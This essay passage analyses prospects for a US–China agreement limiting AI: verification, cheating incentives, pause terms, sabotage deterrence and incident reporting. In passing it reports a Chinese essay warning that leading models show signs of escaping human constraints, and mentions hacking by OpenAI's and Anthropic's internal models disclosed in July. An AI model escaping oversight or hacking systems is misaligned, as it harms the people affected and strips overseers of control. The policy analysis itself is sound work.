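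According to Bessent, the Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first phrase is much broader, since it would cover a drone picking its own target, and few generals would call a single drone strike a major action. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). To verify it, each side would have to inspect the other's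 command systems, which would be much harder than counting chips.

| Date | What the governments agreed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI's role in warning and advice |
| 23–25 September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Which incidents count, and how soon to report them |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans should take part in major military decisions (American account) | What "major" means, and how anyone would check |

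Chip policy has meanwhile developed separately. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department moved to tighten its restrictions on AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved at the meeting. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

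### How much each government wants a limit

Chinese official language about AI has become more alarmed. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). An essay in *Qiushi* is a good guide to what Chinese officials can now say openly, but it is not an offer of an agreement and doesn't commit the government to slowing down its own companies.

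China's formal proposals are older and milder. Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, along with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan calls for risk assessment and shared safety standards, but it also calls for sharing technology and building more data centres, especially in poorer countries, which is nearly the opposite of capping compute.

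Beijing also objects to agreements that leave it out. In November, when a reporter asked about an American deal with nine countries on AI supply chains, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said countries should not form closed, exclusive circles (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)). So Chinese negotiators would probably want to discuss chip restrictions in any talks about a limit.

On the American side, Trump is the main obstacle. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). In September he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Vice-President JD Vance has been less definite. When Ross Douthat asked him in a May 2025 *New York Times* interview whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous, Vance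 said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of its AI. Taken literally, his answer is an objection to pausing alone, and it leaves open what he would think if China paused too.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. An American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory, so the bill's pause would be one-sided unless China did something similar.

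The Chinese government talks more about the danger, and the American government has more to give up because it is ahead. Neither has said what limit it would accept. A serious accident could change that quickly, which is one reason to work out the terms before either government wants a limit.

### Would either side keep its word?

The most thorough case against any agreement is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), by Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that China wants AI arms control for two reasons: it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey, and it is behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

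The difference between the two legal systems is real. An American company that secretly broke the limit would risk lawsuits, leaks and a congressional hearing, while a Chinese laboratory breaking it on the party's orders would have much less to fear at home. In the simple race model, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d*, where *d* is the chance that the other side finds out, and honesty is worth 3. Suppose *d* is 90% for an American violation and 20% for a Chinese one:

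United States: 4 − 3 × 0.9 = 1.3

China: 4 − 3 × 0.2 = 3.4

The United States would comply and China would cheat, as Dodge and Hochberg predict. But inspections would only have to raise the Chinese figure from 20% to a little over 33% for China to comply too. Their argument is therefore strong against relying on each country's own laws, but weaker against an agreement with inspectors.

They also point out that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles while the other powers watched, and that the Soviet Union had a poor record of keeping agreements. That record was worst where nobody could check, as with biological weapons. The Soviets also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear it down. Under the INF Treaty, with inspectors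 on site, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles by 1991 and the Americans 846, though Russia later broke that treaty with a new missile. The Soviet experience suggests that a determined government will cheat when it expects to get away with it, and that inspections make it less confident that it will.

Dodge and Hochberg reply that AI cannot be inspected in this way, because computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". This objection, like a similar one from Vaynman and Volpe, is stronger against rules on how people use AI than against a ceiling on large training runs. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires a lot of counting, since they want strict controls on chips, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". The main difference between their policy and an agreed limit is that Washington can refuse a sale on its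 own, but needs China's permission to send inspectors to a Chinese data centre.

Their point about China being behind is harder to answer. Suppose the two countries accept the same ceiling on training runs, set at the size of the largest American run today. If China is six months behind, it can reach the ceiling in about six months, while American developers wait there. The United States would give up most of its lead in training compute in exchange for a safer world. It would keep some advantage, because researchers would still find better methods and America would still have more chips for running models. But a president would have reason to accept this only if he thought uncontrolled AI, including American AI, was a bigger danger than losing a lead of a few months.

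China has its own reasons to doubt that the United States would keep to a limit. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which would be hard to get for any deal with Beijing. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Even if an open society obeys its treaties while they last, as Dodge and Hochberg say, it can still leave them after an election.

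### When would a pause end, and who else would have to join?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raises problems that would remain even if both countries were honest. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces five questions he wants supporters of a pause to answer. He asks what would have to happen before the pause could end, and who would decide if the two governments disagreed. He also asks whether Washington would need capital controls to stop Americans from funding chip factories and AI laboratories in other countries, and whether it would have to take away researchers' passports. He notes that autocracies commonly use such measures, so perhaps the agreement would have to include every country able to host large data centres.

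Negotiators could partly settle how the limit ends by choosing what happens if the governments disagree. The limit could last until both agree to lift it, which would let either government keep it in place, or lapse after two years unless both renew it, which would let either end it. A country confident of winning the race would prefer the limit that lapses, while one more afraid of an accident would prefer the limit that lasts. Arms-control treaties usually let a party leave after giving notice, which was six months under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. On the earlier estimate that China would need 52 days for a leading training run if it pooled its chips, six months' notice would give the United States enough time to restart its own work before the first new run began.

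The two countries would also need a standard for ending the pause. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that they first build ways to monitor each other, then agree on a "red line" that would start the pause and "green lines" that would end it. The green lines would be hard to write because nobody has a test that can show that a system much smarter than its testers is safe. A government whose own model had nearly passed would also be tempted to say that it had passed.

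Ball's worry about other countries is reasonable, but a limit on compute would need less coercion than he fears. Researchers who moved to another country would still need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and only a few suppliers could provide them. The two governments could make those suppliers sell large quantities only to countries that accepted the limit. Washington already uses narrower versions of the measures he describes. Since 2022 it has restricted Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, and since January 2025 it has barred some American investment in Chinese AI. Neither rule required it to confiscate passports. A ban on AI research, rather than on large training runs, would need coercion much closer to what Ball describes, because researchers can take their ideas anywhere.

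A deal between two countries can weaken as others catch up. The INF Treaty did not bind China, which built a large force of the type of missile that the Americans and Russians had given up, and Trump cited this as one reason for leaving the treaty. Two countries may be enough to start limiting compute, but they probably couldn't maintain the limit for ten years without others joining.

Scott Alexander thinks most critics of a pause never address whether the two countries would agree to a limit and keep to it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he imagines a supporter who keeps proposing a mutual, monitored pause and an opponent who keeps answering that America can't pause alone. He says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes the campaign group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, who all want China included.

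This is a fair reply to Bessent's "the Chinese won't pause", because Bessent assumed what negotiations would try to change. It doesn't answer Ball, or Dodge and Hochberg, who are all discussing an agreement that binds both countries. Alexander accepts that China might refuse or secretly cheat, and says those are the objections he would like to debate. He also notes that a pause in training could leave existing chatbots running, which would make the pause less disruptive but would do nothing about the dangerous models that already exist.

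### What happens after a violation

Finding a violation is useful only if someone responds to it. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation and *r* the chance that the other government then acts. In the same model, cheating is worth 4 − 3*dr* and honesty is worth 3, so the agreement holds when *d* × *r* is at least one third. If a cheater thinks there is only an even chance of a response, inspectors have to catch two violations in three. If it thinks the chance is below one third, even perfect inspections won't deter it. The Versailles limits on German arms failed in this way, because other governments knew about the violations but didn't act on them.

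The simplest response to cheating is for the honest country to restart its own large training runs, so that the cheater loses what it had hoped to gain. This threat is believable because carrying it out is in the honest country's interest. But doing so would destroy the agreement the threat is meant to protect, and a government that fears an AI disaster may hesitate to bring one closer. The honest country could also take too long to respond. Washington publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but didn't leave it until 2019. At the recent pace, the compute used for leading models would double ten times in five years.

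A milder penalty would do less damage if inspectors made a mistake, but it would also deter less. Suppose that a country found in violation ends up with 2 points instead of 1, because the other side suspends only part of the agreement, and that inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country one time in ten. Honesty is then worth 2.9 points and cheating 4 − 2*d*, so the chance of detection, *d*, has to reach 55% to deter cheating. If the whole agreement collapses after an accusation, honesty is worth 2.8 and *d* has to reach only 40%. The choice of penalty should therefore depend on how accurate inspections are. If inspectors using satellite images often mistook one kind of data centre for another, their findings would be a poor basis for ending the whole agreement automatically.

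If one country broke the agreement, the other could impose trade penalties, a middle option between doing nothing and resuming the race. Each government knows where the other is vulnerable, since China depends on foreign chipmaking machines and the United States on Chinese rare earths. But Washington already withholds its best chips, so it could threaten to cut off only what it still sells or had begun to sell under the agreement. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, and companies would lobby against them immediately. A penalty written into the agreement would be more believable than one politicians had to devise during a crisis.

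In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on a harsher threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If one country tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. They might begin by spying, then quietly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. Knowing this, no country would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this position, because data centres are large and easy to damage. To make the situation more stable, they want governments to state clearly what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and let each other see more of their projects.

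MAIM needs no treaty, so it appeals to people who think China would never keep one. It could also back up a treaty as a last resort. But Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticise the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the danger is obvious. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford doubts that rivals would know enough about each other's progress to judge when to act. If AI improves gradually, no single day is clearly the last chance to stop it, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

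Sabotage might also achieve little. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a wrecked run loses only the work since the last copy. Suppose a country plans to use three million chips for a 35-day run, and an attack destroys 30% of them before it starts. The run would then take 50 days, so the attacker would have risked war with a nuclear power to cause a 15-day delay. A longer delay would require repeated attacks, whereas a single nuclear strike would be a disaster for its victim. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

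The threat of sabotage could make an arms-control agreement harder to check. Inspectors need a list of data centres, and an air force could use the same list to choose targets. A country that expected sabotage would have reason to hide its chips, spread them out or put them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues want projects to stay visible because they see this danger, but a government would be taking a large risk by making its most valuable sites easy to attack. Many of those sites also run ordinary services for hospitals, banks and foreign customers. But great powers will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and agreed limits and a working hotline would give them fewer occasions to try it.

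### Steps that need less trust

The two governments could begin with measures that would still be useful if one of them cheated. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (October 2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three subjects for the next talks. The two governments would agree on what counts as a serious risk, set rules for reporting incidents, and bring AI into wider exchanges with more countries. The rules would cover which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a government that doesn't report one.

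Such rules would help define what the September channel is for. Officials could use the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models, disclosed in July, to decide which incidents deserve a call within hours and which can wait for a monthly meeting. But the channel would help only if both sides answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused the American defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

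Abiri points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a start. Neither country would need to trust the other much, because each gains from testing its own models properly whatever its rival does. But a good test for dangerous abilities can reveal how to produce them, so the two sides would probably share general methods and keep the details of attacks and weapons to themselves.

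Advance notice of large training runs would come closer to a limit on compute. A good precedent is the 1988 agreement that requires the United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch area and the expected landing area. The agreement made each country less likely to mistake a test for an attack, though it did not limit the number of missiles.

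A notice for AI might give the site, the approximate number of chips and the expected start and finish of any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run would take about ten months with 100,000 chips, so only the largest developers would have to file notices. The notice need not include code, data or the purpose of the model. Companies keep their training schedules secret, but they could report to their own government, which would pass the notice to the other government in confidence.

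Each government could compare these notices with what it already knew from satellites and intelligence agencies. A few years of accurate notices would give both some reason to think that the other would report honestly under a limit. If they discovered a very large unannounced run, they would do so before either had given up any chips. Notices would miss smaller runs, and competitors might learn from them when to expect a new model. They would also leave each country free to train any model it wanted, which is probably why Trump and Xi could accept them sooner than a limit.
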